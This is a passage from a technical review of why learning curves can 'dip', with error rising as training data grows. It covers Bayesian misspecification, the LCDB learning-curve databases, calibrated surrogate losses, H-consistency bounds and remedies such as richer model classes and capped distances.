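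The misspecification is mild. The noise model assumes that mistakes are equally likely on all objects, but some objects are harder to classify than others. In a variant of the construction, c₀ makes mistakes only on hard objects and is the Bayes classifier for the whole problem. The learner still fails, even though its list includes c₀ and the prior probability it gives c₀ can be arbitrarily close to 1.

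How much this matters in practice depends on the prior and on how classifiers are converted into probabilities. If the prior falls off like 1/k² instead of 1/k, naming the lucky classifier takes twice as many bits, and the failure with μ = 20% disappears. The failure can still occur when the good classifier is more accurate, for example when μ = 5% and the bad classifiers have error rates of up to 7.2%. Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians rarely convert yes-or-no classifiers into probabilities in this way. With decision trees, for instance, they usually allow a different noise rate in each leaf, which avoids the misspecification.

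A consistent alternative exists for the same list and prior. It minimises the training error rate plus a penalty,

√[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln n) / 2n].

With 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier has no training errors but a penalty of about 0.46. The total for c₀ is lower, at about 0.26 (a training error rate of 0.2 plus a penalty of 0.06), so the method selects c₀. The method targets the error rate directly and no longer trades bits spent describing a classifier one for one against bits spent recording its mistakes.

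### A regression problem, and a weaker use of the data

Because that construction is artificial, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression. The learner predicted a number, and they measured its squared error. In their main experiments, the outcome depended on four of 50 or 100 measurements. For each training example they tossed a coin, and on heads they replaced the example with a point where all the measurements and the outcome were zero. These points lie exactly on the true regression line, but they violate the linear model's assumption that the amount of noise is the same everywhere, because about half of the data now have none.

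Bayesian averaging over models of different sizes predicted poorly on such data. As the sample grew, the posterior moved toward models with more and more irrelevant measurements. A learner using a single large model of fixed size did recover, but it needed a far larger sample than a correct model would. The problem is therefore temporary, unlike a dip. The best model in the family for log-likelihood is also the best for squared error here, so once the learner has converged, there is no gap between the surrogate optimum and the best-in-class model.

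Averaging causes the delay. A mixture of many linear models can behave differently from any one of them. Its predictions are confident near zero, where all the models give nearly the same prediction, and uncertain elsewhere, which matches the uneven noise better than any single model in the family can. The mixture therefore has an excellent log-likelihood, and Grünwald and van Ommen attribute its poor squared error to this close match.

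Their remedy is to give the data less weight. The tempered posterior multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · likelihood(θ)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. To choose η, the SafeBayes method goes through the training examples in order and predicts each one from the examples before it. In its basic version, it measures the average log loss of single models drawn from the tempered posterior, rather than the log loss of their mixture, and picks the η with the lowest total. A mixture of bad models therefore can't score well just because its combined predictions fit the data. In one experiment with 100 points, the method chose η of about 0.4 and predicted well where the standard posterior overfitted. When the model was correct, it did almost as well as standard Bayes.

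The same idea would fix the classifier in the 1,000-example calculation above. With η = ½, the mistakes of c₀ add 361 bits to its total instead of 722. Naming a classifier with no training mistakes still takes 600 bits. The bad classifier with the lowest total makes about 200 training mistakes and totals about 410 bits. The good classifier, c₀, therefore wins by roughly 50 bits, and its lead grows with the sample size.

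The proof that SafeBayes converges requires a bound on how much more probable one model can make an outcome than another, and it applies to an average of the posteriors from all the sample sizes so far. Grünwald and van Ommen say that more study is needed to learn whether such failures occur with real-world data. Tempering is an improvement only for a particular purpose, because someone who cares about log loss already gets good results from the standard posterior and has no reason to give it up.

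## Evidence from experiments and real datasets

Constructed problems show that dipping can happen but not how often it does. Loog and Viering wrote in 2022 that many practitioners dismiss rising learning curves as a product of artificial settings, though nobody had shown that real data are free of them. Two large databases of measured learning curves now allow a rough count of the curves that dip.

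### Two databases, two verdicts

To build the first database, *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) trained 20 standard classifiers on 246 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, though Yan and colleagues later counted fewer than 196 datasets with curves. They started at 16 training examples, multiplied the size by √2 at each step, and averaged the error over 25 random splits of each dataset. They measured misbehaviour by the largest rise in error from one training size to the next, and concluded that "the large majority of learning curves is, largely, well-behaved".

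That measure detects sudden jumps better than dips. If the error rises by half a percentage point at each of 20 steps, it ends up ten points higher, but the largest single rise is only half a point. Mohr and colleagues also found far fewer violations when they ignored training sets below 64 or 256 examples. This is limited evidence against dipping, because cutting off the start of a curve can remove the minimum of a dip. In the three-lobe problem, for example, the best training set has only two examples.

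For LCDB 1.1, Yan and colleagues raised the number of classifiers to 32 and the number of datasets to 265, and measured four times as many training sizes as before. All the datasets are tabular, meaning each object is a row of measurements. The main analysis uses the 72 datasets in CC-18, a curated benchmark that leaves out very easy problems.

For each curve, they find the two training sizes with the largest rise in error between them, however far apart, and apply a paired t-test to the 25 repeats. Picking the largest of many rises makes false positives more likely, so they divide the 5% significance level by the number of pairs (a Bonferroni correction). A curve from 16 to 1,024 examples has 49 training sizes and 1,176 pairs, so a rise counts only if its p-value is below about 0.00004.

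A dip is a significant rise in error that ends at the last training size. A peak needs a significant rise followed by a significant fall, and its top must lie significantly above the straight line between the points on either side. Without the significance test, nearly every flat, noisy curve would count as a dip, because its lowest point would rarely be its last.

Yan and colleagues call a curve ill-behaved if it rises significantly or if it is significantly non-convex, meaning it bulges above a straight line between two of its points. On the 72 datasets without feature scaling, 14.9% of the curves are ill-behaved, 5.0% peak, and 6.1% dip. On all 265 datasets, 15.4% are ill-behaved and 6.9% dip. By the same tests, 8.1% of the curves in the older database are ill-behaved and 4.6% dip. With a less cautious correction for multiple testing, the ill-behaved share in the new database rises to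 about 19%.

The earlier and newer analyses disagree less than they appear to, since about 85% of curves pass the newer tests too. Yan and colleagues mainly object that the earlier analysis showed that extreme violations are rare but did not test how many smaller ones were significant.

### Which classifiers dip

The overall share of dips, 6.1%, is not much above the 5% of false alarms that the test could produce in the worst case. But false alarms should be spread fairly evenly across classifiers, at no more than about four each over 72 datasets, and the dips are spread unevenly. The table converts the percentages that Yan and colleagues give for each classifier into numbers of datasets.

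| Classifier | Dips, unscaled | Dips, min-max scaling | Dips, standardised | Peaks, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid support vector machine | 41 | 41 | 39 | 2 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 22 | 24 | 23 | 9 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 14 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Bernoulli naive Bayes | 8 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Nearest mean | 4 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Ridge (penalised least squares) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
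| Linear support vector machine | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sigmoid support vector machine, which builds its score from S-shaped functions of the inputs, accounts for 41 of the 119 dips. Its training problem need not be convex, so the algorithm may not reach the surrogate optimum. Quadratic discriminant analysis accounts for 22 more. Yan and colleagues write that they excluded it because its curves were not reproducible, but the counts for the individual classifiers give 6.1% and 14.9% only if it is included. Excluding quadratic discriminant analysis lowers the dipping share to 5.2%, and excluding the sigmoid machine as well lowers it to 3.1%.

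Most of the remaining dips belong to naive Bayes and the nearest mean classifier, which fit a simple model to each class. This is consistent with the theory that a wrong probability model can make a classifier converge to a poor limit. Yan and colleagues also tried versions of naive Bayes that model categorical columns separately, which removes one obvious error in the model. But these versions were not always more accurate, and their learning curves were ill-behaved about as often. The nearest mean result relates most closely to the 2012 paper, because nobody had previously seen this classifier dip outside artificial problems.

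Linear classifiers trained on convex losses, the subject of the worst-case theorems, rarely dip. Ridge, the linear support vector machine and logistic regression together dip on 5 of 216 unscaled curves, fewer than chance alone could produce. The classifier that minimizes their surrogate loss may still often be worse than the best linear classifier, since a gap between the two need not produce a dip.

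### Scaling, boosting and neural networks

Measurements in different units can differ in size by factors of thousands, which distorts distances and slows the training of neural networks. Dips might therefore come from failing to rescale the data. Yan and colleagues tested two standard remedies: min-max scaling, which maps each measurement to the range from 0 to 1, and standardisation, which gives each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

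Neither min-max scaling nor standardisation removes dipping. The published shares of learning curves that dip are 6.1% without scaling, 8.5% with min-max scaling and 6.3% with standardisation, but the unscaled figure includes four newer methods that the other two leave out. For the same 23 classifiers, the unscaled share is 7.1%. Standardisation produces negative values, which two versions of naive Bayes can't handle, and their missing curves are counted as not dipping. Among the other 21 classifiers, standardisation lowers the share only from 7.3% to 6.9%. Min-max scaling more than triples the number of dips for the nearest mean classifier. Scaling changes which measurements dominate the distance to each mean, so it can move the decision boundary in either direction.

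The methods that people now favour for tabular data almost never dip:

- Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, dips on none of the 72 datasets and about 2 of the 265. CatBoost, a newer boosting method, dips on none of the 72 and one of the 265.
- RealMLP, a neural network with carefully chosen default settings, never dips. An ordinary small neural network dips on 2 of the 72 datasets without scaling and on none with standardisation.
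- TabPFN v2, a network trained in advance to classify small tables, dips on none of the 210 datasets that it could handle.
- TabNet, another neural network, dips on one of the 72 datasets and 11 of the 265. Nearly three quarters of its curves are ill-behaved, but mostly because the error drops abruptly at some training size.

The comparison somewhat favours RealMLP and TabPFN, whose developers had used some of the same datasets in designing them. Still, flexible methods ought to do well here, because a richer model class reduces the need to compromise between groups of objects when minimising a surrogate loss. But Yan and colleagues report severe dipping by tree ensembles on a dataset of endgame positions from the board game Dou Shou Qi.

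### Decision trees and parity

Before the databases existed, the evidence consisted of scattered cases. One of the oldest concerns C4.5, a method that grows a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the data on whichever measurement best separates the labels at that step. *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law* (Frey and Fisher, 1999) mainly used a power law with diminishing returns to predict the error on ordinary datasets. Loog and Viering recount that Frey and Fisher also tried an artificial problem with binary measurements, where the label depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. The test error on that problem rose with the size of the training set.

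Frey and Fisher blamed the greedy choice of splits, which Loog and Viering consider closely related to a mismatched objective. On this problem, no single measurement helps predict the label, so C4.5 has no basis for choosing its first split. More data can then increase the error on combinations the tree has not seen. Changing one measurement always flips the label, so the combinations most similar to an unseen one all have the opposite label. If the training set contains every combination except one, a tree that keeps splitting until each leaf has a single label is certain to misclassify the missing one. With only a few training examples, it would classify that combination correctly about half the time.

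This rise counts as dipping only under some test conditions. A decision tree can represent the parity rule exactly, so the model class is not misspecified. With unlimited random data, the training set would eventually contain every combination, and a fully grown tree would make no mistakes. The error can keep rising only if the test uses unseen combinations or the method stops splitting too early.

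Brumen, Rozman and colleagues (2014), in *Best-Fit Learning Curve Model for the C4.5 Algorithm*, measured C4.5's learning curves on 121 public datasets. Loog and Viering point to one curve where error rises, and they suspect similar behavior in 34 others that the fitted formulas described poorly. A poor fit is weak evidence of a dip, since a peak or an abrupt improvement can also cause one. In LCDB 1.1, a single decision tree dips on only one of the 72 datasets.

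### Nearest neighbours and ranking

Some reported dips use a measure other than the error rate, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive object a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it measures how well the scores rank objects, regardless of the threshold. Viering and Loog cite work by Hess and Wei in which the AUC of nearest-neighbour classifiers got worse with more training data. The classifiers were trained on cancer data from microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. The proposed explanation is a mismatch, because the nearest-neighbour method does not optimise the AUC.

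Anomaly detection programs look for rare, unusual objects without using any labels. A simple detector takes a sample of the data and scores each new object by its distance from the nearest sampled object. Viering and Loog note that the learning curves of such detectors have been called "gravity defying" because the detectors get worse with more data.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1% of objects are anomalies, all identical and far from the normal objects, which are spread over a compact region. If the sample contains no anomaly, every anomaly is further from the sample than any normal object, so the ranking is perfect. Once the sample contains one, every new anomaly has a distance of zero and ranks below all the normal objects. The expected AUC with n sampled objects is therefore 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 for 10 objects, 0.37 for 100 and 0.01 for 500. In this example the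 decline is permanent, because the detector works only if anomalies have no close neighbours in the sample, and a large enough sample will almost certainly contain some anomalies.

These curves count as dips if the definition covers any score that a method does not optimise. They are not direct evidence about the error rate, which can improve while the ranking gets worse. In the LCDB counts, which are more relevant to the error rate, nearest neighbours dip on 6 of the 72 unscaled datasets. Yan and colleagues say it was not known that this method could misbehave, but Loog and Viering credit Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi with an earlier constructed problem on which the method's learning curve rises locally.

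### Chosen examples and borrowed examples

In active learning, the program chooses which objects a person should label next, in the hope of needing fewer labels. Loog and Viering report that the error is regularly lowest before all the available labels are used, so some of the later labels must have made the classifier worse. Once all the labels are used, the active learner has the same training set as an ordinary learner.

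The eleven-point problem for squared loss shows why this is plausible. Least squares misclassified the point at 1 because of five easy points at 100. A learner that trained only on points near the boundary would use the six points at −1 and 1 and fit the line f(x) = x, which classifies all eleven correctly. It would misclassify a point only after adding the far points to its training set. Loog and Viering suggest that active learners may beat ordinary ones merely because the way they choose examples brings the training objective closer to the error rate.

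A rise in error on an active learning curve does not count as dipping, because dipping is defined by the average error over random training sets. Active learning selects its examples, and a well-chosen subset can give lower error than the full dataset even if random subsets of the same size do not.

Negative transfer is an even looser analogy. Transfer learning supplements scarce data from the problem of interest (the target) with plentiful data from a related problem (the source). For example, a hospital might add records from another hospital whose patients differ from its own. Transfer is negative if more source data raise the error on the target. Loog and Viering say negative transfer "can be interpreted as dipping", with the mismatch arising because training uses both source and target data but evaluation uses only target data.

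As the share of source data grows, the classifier moves toward the one that suits the source, much as adding unlabelled examples shifts the classifier when the model is wrong. But only the source data increase along this curve, and they come from a different distribution than the target data, so negative transfer could occur even if training minimised the error rate itself.

### Reading a dip from a finite curve

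Even with ordinary random training sets, a peak can be mistaken for a dip if the data end too early. This is likely to happen with linear discriminant analysis, which often peaks. If a dataset has 2,000 measurements per example but only about 2,000 examples, the curve ends near the top of the peak and meets the criterion for dipping. On the full collection of 265 datasets, this classifier dips on 7.2% and peaks on 24.5%, but some of those dips may be incomplete peaks.

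Training software can also create a false appearance of dipping. Yan and colleagues noticed that the ordinary neural network's error peaked at similar training sizes on different datasets. The software processes examples in batches of fixed size, and at those training sizes the last batch held only one or a few examples, which disrupted the fit. If the last measurement is taken at such a size, the curve ends in a rise that the surrogate loss did not cause.

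Measurement noise is also substantial. The validation set is 9% of the dataset, so a dataset of 1,000 objects leaves 90 for measuring the error. An error rate of 20% measured on 90 objects has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Averaging over 25 repeats reduces this noise, and comparing two training sizes on the same validation objects cancels some of what remains. However, all 25 repeats reuse the same dataset, so they are not independent, although the t-test assumes they are. This can make a rise in error look more certain than it is, while the Bonferroni correction makes the test more likely to miss real rises.

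The corrections also make the counts for different shapes hard to compare. Every dip is a rise, so no classifier can truly dip on more datasets than it rises on. Yet nearest neighbours show a significant dip on 6 of the 72 unscaled datasets and a significant rise on only 3. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the tests differ in strictness. The test for dips presumably corrects for fewer comparisons because it fixes the last training size.

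Another objection is that all the classifiers used default settings at every sample size. A practitioner would normally adjust the penalty on large weights, or the number of neighbours, as the data grew. This could matter a lot for nearest neighbours, which can dip when the number of neighbours is fixed. Yan and colleagues respond that the defaults are reasonable values that the software's users have settled on. They leave tuned classifiers to future work because of the computing time needed, as the existing database already took 800,000 processor hours.

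Confirming a dip would not establish its cause. The most direct evidence of a mismatch between the training loss and the error rate would be that the loss, measured on new data, keeps falling while the error rate rises. LCDB 1.1 records both logistic loss and error rate, which would allow this check for logistic regression and most of the neural networks, but those methods rarely dip. Naive Bayes and quadratic discriminant analysis dip much more often, but LCDB 1.1 does not record the joint likelihood they maximise. Yan and colleagues describe the causes as unclear.

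The database also provides little evidence about the largest neural networks. Scaling studies of these networks use far more data, but Yan and colleagues note that such studies measure far fewer training sizes, so a modest rise in error could go undetected between two measurements. For deep networks, Loog and Viering describe peaks in the learning curve but no lasting rise in error on ordinary random training data.

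## What rules dipping out, and which remedies work

A method's learning curve can't dip if its expected error rate tends to the best-in-class error. Whatever the training set, the method returns a member of its model class H, and no member has an error rate below the best-in-class error, R01(H):

R̄(n) = E[R01(A(Sₙ))] ≥ R01(H) = the limit of the curve.

Such a curve may still rise in places. The inequality also means that a curve can't dip further below its limit than the distance between that limit and the best-in-class error. For the nearest mean classifier with its far lobe at 2.5, this distance was 1.1 percentage points, so choosing a smaller sample could have improved on the limiting error by at most that much.

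A method can close the gap by minimising the error rate itself, or by using a classification-calibrated loss with a model class that contains the loss's optimum.

### Minimising the error rate itself

If the model class has limited flexibility, as linear classifiers do in a fixed number of dimensions, the training error approaches the true error evenly across the class. The error of the classifier with the fewest training mistakes then approaches the lowest true error in the class, and dipping is impossible. With a single measurement, one can find this classifier quickly by sorting the n training points and trying the n + 1 possible thresholds in both directions. On the three-lobe problem, this gives an error rate of 0.27 instead of 0.50. With many measurements, the search becomes computationally infeasible, which is why surrogate losses are used.

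Loog and Viering consider dipping ruled out whenever a learner minimises the loss used for evaluation. That is too strong, because the class must also have limited flexibility. Grünwald and Langford's infinite list of classifiers is a counterexample. Its first classifier is wrong on 20% of objects and each of the others on 30%, but for any finite training set, some classifier on the list makes no mistakes at all. If the learner picks the earliest such classifier, it picks the first one only when that one has made no mistakes, which has probability 0.8ⁿ. So

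R̄(n) = 0.3 − 0.1 · 0.8ⁿ,

which is 0.22 with one example, 0.29 with ten and 0.30 in the limit. This learner minimises the error rate and still dips.

### Calibrated losses

Let p be the probability of a positive label at some input x. A score of s at x has an expected loss of

C(s) = p φ(s) + (1 − p) φ(−s).

A loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever p differs from ½, the lowest value of C over scores with the wrong sign is strictly higher than its lowest value overall. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when its derivative at zero exists and is negative. All three standard losses meet this condition, but their best scores differ. At p = 0.8, the best score is 0.6 for squared loss, 1.39 for logistic loss and 1 for hinge loss.

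If the model class contains a function whose score at every x has the lowest expected surrogate loss, that function also minimizes the surrogate loss overall, and its signs agree with the Bayes classifier. As the training set grows, the error then tends to the Bayes error, which is also the lowest error in the class, so the learning curve can't dip.

A class that merely contains the ideal decision boundary gives no such protection. The eleven-point example showed this for squared loss, but it also happens on ordinary-looking data. Suppose 90% of objects are negative and follow a Gaussian centred at −1, while 10% are positive and follow a Gaussian centred at 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The log odds are exactly linear, 2x − ln 9, so the Bayes classifier is a threshold at 1.10, with an error rate of 7.0%. Logistic regression converges to it, because linear scores contain the optimum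 for the logistic loss. The optimum for the squared loss, 2p − 1, is an S-shaped curve here, which a linear score cannot match. Least squares puts its threshold at 2.22 and has an error rate of 8.9%, not much better than the 10% from labelling everything negative.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the two classes in this example were equally common, least squares would put its threshold at zero by symmetry. That is the correct threshold, even though the model would still be wrong.

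### Converting excess loss into excess error

Training never reaches the optimum exactly, so it helps to know how much error a small excess loss can hide. Write θ for |2p − 1|. A classifier that picks the less probable label at x adds θ to the error rate there, compared with the Bayes classifier. It also pays an excess surrogate loss of at least

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − (lowest value of C at that x),

because, for a convex calibrated loss, the least costly score on the wrong side is zero. The function ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, so averaging over x and applying Jensen's inequality gives the bound of Bartlett and colleagues:

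ψ(R01(f) − Bayes error) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*,

where Rφ* is the lowest expected loss of any function whatsoever.

For the hinge loss, φ(0) = 1 and the best score is 1 or −1, with an expected loss of 1 − θ. So ψ(θ) = θ, and the excess error is at most the excess hinge loss. For the squared loss, C(s) = 1 − 2θs + s² when the positive label is more probable. Its minimum, at s = θ, is 1 − θ², so ψ(θ) = θ² and the excess error is at most the square root of the excess squared loss. These bounds guarantee an error within one percentage point of the Bayes error if the excess hinge loss is at most 0.01 or the excess squared loss is at most 0.0001. The bound for the squared loss improves if p is rarely close to 0.5. When every p is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, θ is at least 0.6, and the excess error is at most the excess squared loss divided by 0.6.

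Bartlett and colleagues also proved that no better bound of this form holds for all distributions. But it compares f with the best of all functions, and a restricted model class may not come close to that. The right-hand side splits into two parts:

Rφ(f) − Rφ* = [Rφ(f) − Rφ(H)] + [Rφ(H) − Rφ*],

where Rφ(H) is the lowest expected loss within the class. More data shrink the first bracket and leave the second untouched. In the four-group problem of Ben-David and colleagues, with v = 0.1 and M = 0.05, no label is random, so Rφ* = 0. The best linear score has an expected hinge loss of 0.945. The bound therefore allows an error rate of up to 94.5%, and the actual error rate is 90%. The theorem holds, and nearly with equality, yet it offers no protection.

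Bartlett and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that finding a classifier with a nearly minimal error rate may be computationally infeasible, and claim only that surrogate training can make the upper bound nearly as small as the class allows. In *Large margin classifiers*, a shorter version of the paper, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe summarize the result less carefully, reporting "convergence of misclassification risk to that of the best-performing classifier" in the class for suitably convex losses. But the bound in their theorem includes the second bracket, and least squares on the four-group problem is a counterexample to the summary.

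### Guarantees for a restricted class

From 2022 onwards, Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong developed bounds meant for restricted classes. They call them H-consistency bounds, after the hypothesis set H, another name for the model class. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, builds them around a quantity called the minimizability gap:

Mφ(H) = Rφ(H) − E[lowest expected loss at x of any f in H].

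The first term is the loss of the best single function in the class. The second is the loss one could achieve by choosing a different member of the class at every x, so it is never larger. A typical bound reads

R01(f) − R01(H) + M01(H) ≤ Γ(Rφ(f) − Rφ(H) + Mφ(H)),

where M01(H) is the same gap for the 0-1 loss and Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. After perfect training, f is the surrogate optimum and Rφ(f) − Rφ(H) is zero. What remains is

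R01(f) ≤ R01(H) + Γ(Mφ(H)) − M01(H).

If both gaps are zero, f has the lowest error in its class. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) gives the example of a class with a member that fits perfectly. If the surrogate's gap is positive, perfect training does not guarantee a low error rate.

For linear scores with unlimited weights, this inequality adds nothing to the older bound of Bartlett and colleagues. For any x and any score, some member of the class assigns that score to x, so the second term of the gap is Rφ*. The R01(H) and Rφ(H) terms then cancel, which leaves the older bound. In the four-group problem, the hinge gap is 0.945 and the 0-1 gap is 0.1, so the bound on the error rate is 0.1 + 0.945 − 0.1, the same 94.5% as before.

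*Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) points out that when the class limits the size of its scores, a surrogate's minimizability gap can be strictly smaller than Rφ(H) − Rφ*, which makes the newer bound tighter. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean a lower error. If the slope and intercept in the four-group problem can't exceed 0.1 in size, the hinge gap falls from 0.945 to 0.109, yet the fitted classifier still gets 90% of objects wrong. Zhong's Γ for the hinge loss divides by the largest allowed intercept when that is below 1, so the bound becomes 0.109/0.1, or 109%.

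A large gap also doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier does worse than the best threshold. In the three-group problem from the background section, with the last group at x = 3, least squares has a gap of 0.955 and an error ten percentage points above that of the best threshold. With that group at x = 1, the gap is larger, 0.980, but least squares makes the same mistakes as the best threshold. The gap determines what the theory can guarantee, while the actual extra error depends on where the objects lie.

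Recent work has mostly improved Γ. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) covers smooth losses such as the logistic, for which Γ generally grows like a square root near zero. Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, obtain exponents between 1/2 (a square root) and 1 (a straight line) under a new noise assumption, which restricts only how often a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier on objects whose two labels are almost equally likely. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, construct smooth convex losses with Γ(t) = t, which are straight lines for margins between −1 and 1 and curve outside that range. All of these bounds still contain the minimizability gap. The linear-core losses are convex with a slope of −1 at zero, so they too end up with an error rate of 90% on the four-group problem.

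Calibration can even be a poor guide to choosing a loss for a small function class. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) recounts an example with more than two labels. Cross-entropy, the multi-class form of the logistic loss, leads to the best classifier over all functions but not over linear ones. The Crammer–Singer loss, a multi-class hinge loss, fails over all functions but succeeds in a restricted function class that contains a perfect classifier.

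For linear scores with unlimited weights, it is possible to detect a large minimizability gap, even though Zhong describes the gap as something "that we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". If a flexible model such as gradient boosting has a logistic loss of 0.3 on new data and logistic regression has a loss of 0.5, the gap for logistic regression is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error.

### Six methods on three problems

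The table compares common remedies on three of the earlier problems: the four groups, the one far point in a hundred, and the three lobes with s = 0.25. The entries are error rates with unlimited data, except that the row for the best training set size gives the lowest expected error.

| Method | Four groups | One far point in a hundred | Three lobes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear least squares | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
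| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The same, with distances capped | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| The same, with the best training set size | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Linear, with a narrow S-shaped loss | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Least squares on x, x² and x³ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Best linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

### A richer model class

Adding x² and x³ as extra measurements moves the limit on all three problems more than any other remedy does. On the three lobes, least squares then sets two thresholds, at 0.25 and 1.75. The class now contains a classifier with the Bayes error of 3%, but the fitted one has an error of 8% because the average label is not a polynomial of degree three or less. A dip is still possible, but it could be at most five percentage points deep.

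Enlarging the class of classifiers never raises the minimum surrogate loss, but it can raise the error rate of the classifier that attains that minimum. In the four-group problem, a classifier with constant scores gives every object the same label and is wrong 50% of the time. Moving to linear scores raises the error to 90%, and moving from linear to cubic scores lowers it.

The only sure way to prevent dipping is to let the class grow with the data until it can approximate any function. Ben-David and colleagues describe this as the usual justification for calibrated losses, and object that it typically establishes only what happens in the limit. If the class grows slowly enough for training to keep up, the error tends to the Bayes error and the curve can't dip. However, a larger class needs more data. With 50 measurements, adding all squares and pairwise products raises the number of weights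 in a linear score from 51 to 1,326. The error of least squares without a penalty then tends to peak at around 1,300 examples instead of around 50, so someone with 1,000 examples may see a higher error than before. Still, the flexible methods in LCDB 1.1 almost never dipped, so this remedy has the best support from real data.

### Losses closer to the error rate

Unlike the convex losses, a loss that levels off for large negative margins gives a distant mistake no more than a fixed weight. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, by Diakonikolas, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zarifis, uses the S-shaped loss

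φ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(m/σ)),

with the weight vector fixed at length 1, so that m is a signed distance from the boundary. The loss falls from 1 to 0 as m increases, and a smaller width σ makes it more like the 0-1 loss.

In the four-group problem with σ = 0.1, the classifier in the right direction has an expected loss of 0.44 and the reversed one 0.56. If the choice is only between these two, any σ below about 0.23 selects the correct one, and a larger σ selects the reversed one, as the convex losses do. A very small σ is risky because it puts nearly all the weight on points close to the current boundary, which may all be mislabeled. The algorithm therefore tries a range of σ values and picks the final classifier by its error rate on further examples.

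For half-spaces through the origin and well-spread inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that this method reaches an error of at most a constant times OPT, plus ε, where OPT is the best error rate in the class. They also proved that under Gaussian inputs, flipping the labels of points far from the origin is enough to raise the error from minimizing any convex loss to at least the order of OPT·√log(1/OPT). When the inputs have heavier tails, convex losses do worse, while the S-shaped loss keeps its guarantee.

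The method changes the limiting error, but the proof bounds it only by a constant times OPT, the error of the best half-space, so a dip is still possible. The constants are also so extreme that, for Gaussian inputs, the proof is informative only if the best half-space mislabels fewer than about one object in 30 million. The number of examples grows like d/ε⁴ in d dimensions, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many. Reaching OPT + ε appears to require time exponential in 1/ε even for Gaussian inputs, so a fast method that closes the gap in general is unlikely.

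### Far points and noisy labels

Capping distances takes much less computation. In the four-group problem, moving the outer points in to any distance below 0.45 gives the fitted slope the correct sign, as does any cap below 39 in the far-point problem. Least squares then converges to the best-in-class error on both problems, and the dip disappears. Removing the far points from training would have the same effect. The cap is another setting to choose by validation, and it discards information if distance matters for the label.

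Capping has no effect on the three lobes, because no object there is unusually far away and the two class averages coincide whatever the cap. Removing data would fix the linear classifier only if it removed an entire lobe.

When noisy labels are the problem, collecting several labels for each object and training on the majority vote can change the limit. If each label is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only 0.9% of the time. Cheng and Duchi prove that for a wide range of losses, including some that are not calibrated, training on such votes leads to the best possible predictions as the number of labels per object grows, provided the class contains all functions. Voting can also help linear classifiers, but no fixed number of votes guarantees this, because some noise remains and Long and Servedio's construction works for every noise rate above zero. Five labels also cost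 five times as much as one, and voting would not help with the three lobes, where the labels are hardly noisy.

### Regularisation

A penalty such as λw² has a slope of zero at w = 0, so it cannot change the sign of the fitted weight. In the far-point problem the error depends only on this sign, so the learning curve is the same for every λ. In several dimensions a fixed penalty can rotate the decision boundary, but that won't necessarily reduce the error. If the penalty shrinks toward zero as the data grow, as it usually does in practice, the limiting error doesn't change.

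Regularisation remedies peaking, which comes from unstable estimates, but Loog and Viering report experiments in which it made other non-monotonic curves worse. In their example, a learner estimates the probability that a coin lands heads, with a uniform prior that pulls its estimate toward ½. If the coin is fair, the learner's prediction is perfect before it sees any data, with an expected log loss of 0.693. After one toss it predicts ⅓ or ⅔ and the expected loss rises to 0.752, though unlike in dipping, the loss falls again with more data.

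### Training set size as a setting

Loog and Duin asked whether practitioners should choose the training set size by cross-validation. A practitioner would train classifiers on, say, 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples, measure each one's error on held-out examples, and keep the best. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, training on all these sets takes less than twice as long as training on the largest alone. This method doesn't change which classifier minimizes the surrogate loss, so it only avoids the rise in error without removing its cause.

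The main requirement is validation data. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the error rates of 20 candidates to within five percentage points each, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,300 examples, and estimating them to within one point takes about 33,000. A deep dip is therefore easy to avoid this way, but detecting a shallow one may take more data than avoiding it is worth.

The method becomes more powerful if, instead of training once at each size, one trains on many small subsets and keeps the classifier that does best on the validation data. In the far-point problem, a sample of 11 examples gives the right sign with probability 0.82. The probability that five separate samples, 55 examples in total, all give the wrong sign is only 0.02%. An error of 31% is easy to tell from one of 69% on validation data, so the learner ends up at the best-in-class error, which is below the lowest point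 of the original curve. This does change the limiting error, because validation now selects by the error rate itself and surrogate training only supplies the candidates. In high dimensions, training on a small sample rarely produces a classifier near the best one, and the number of subsets needed can become impractical.

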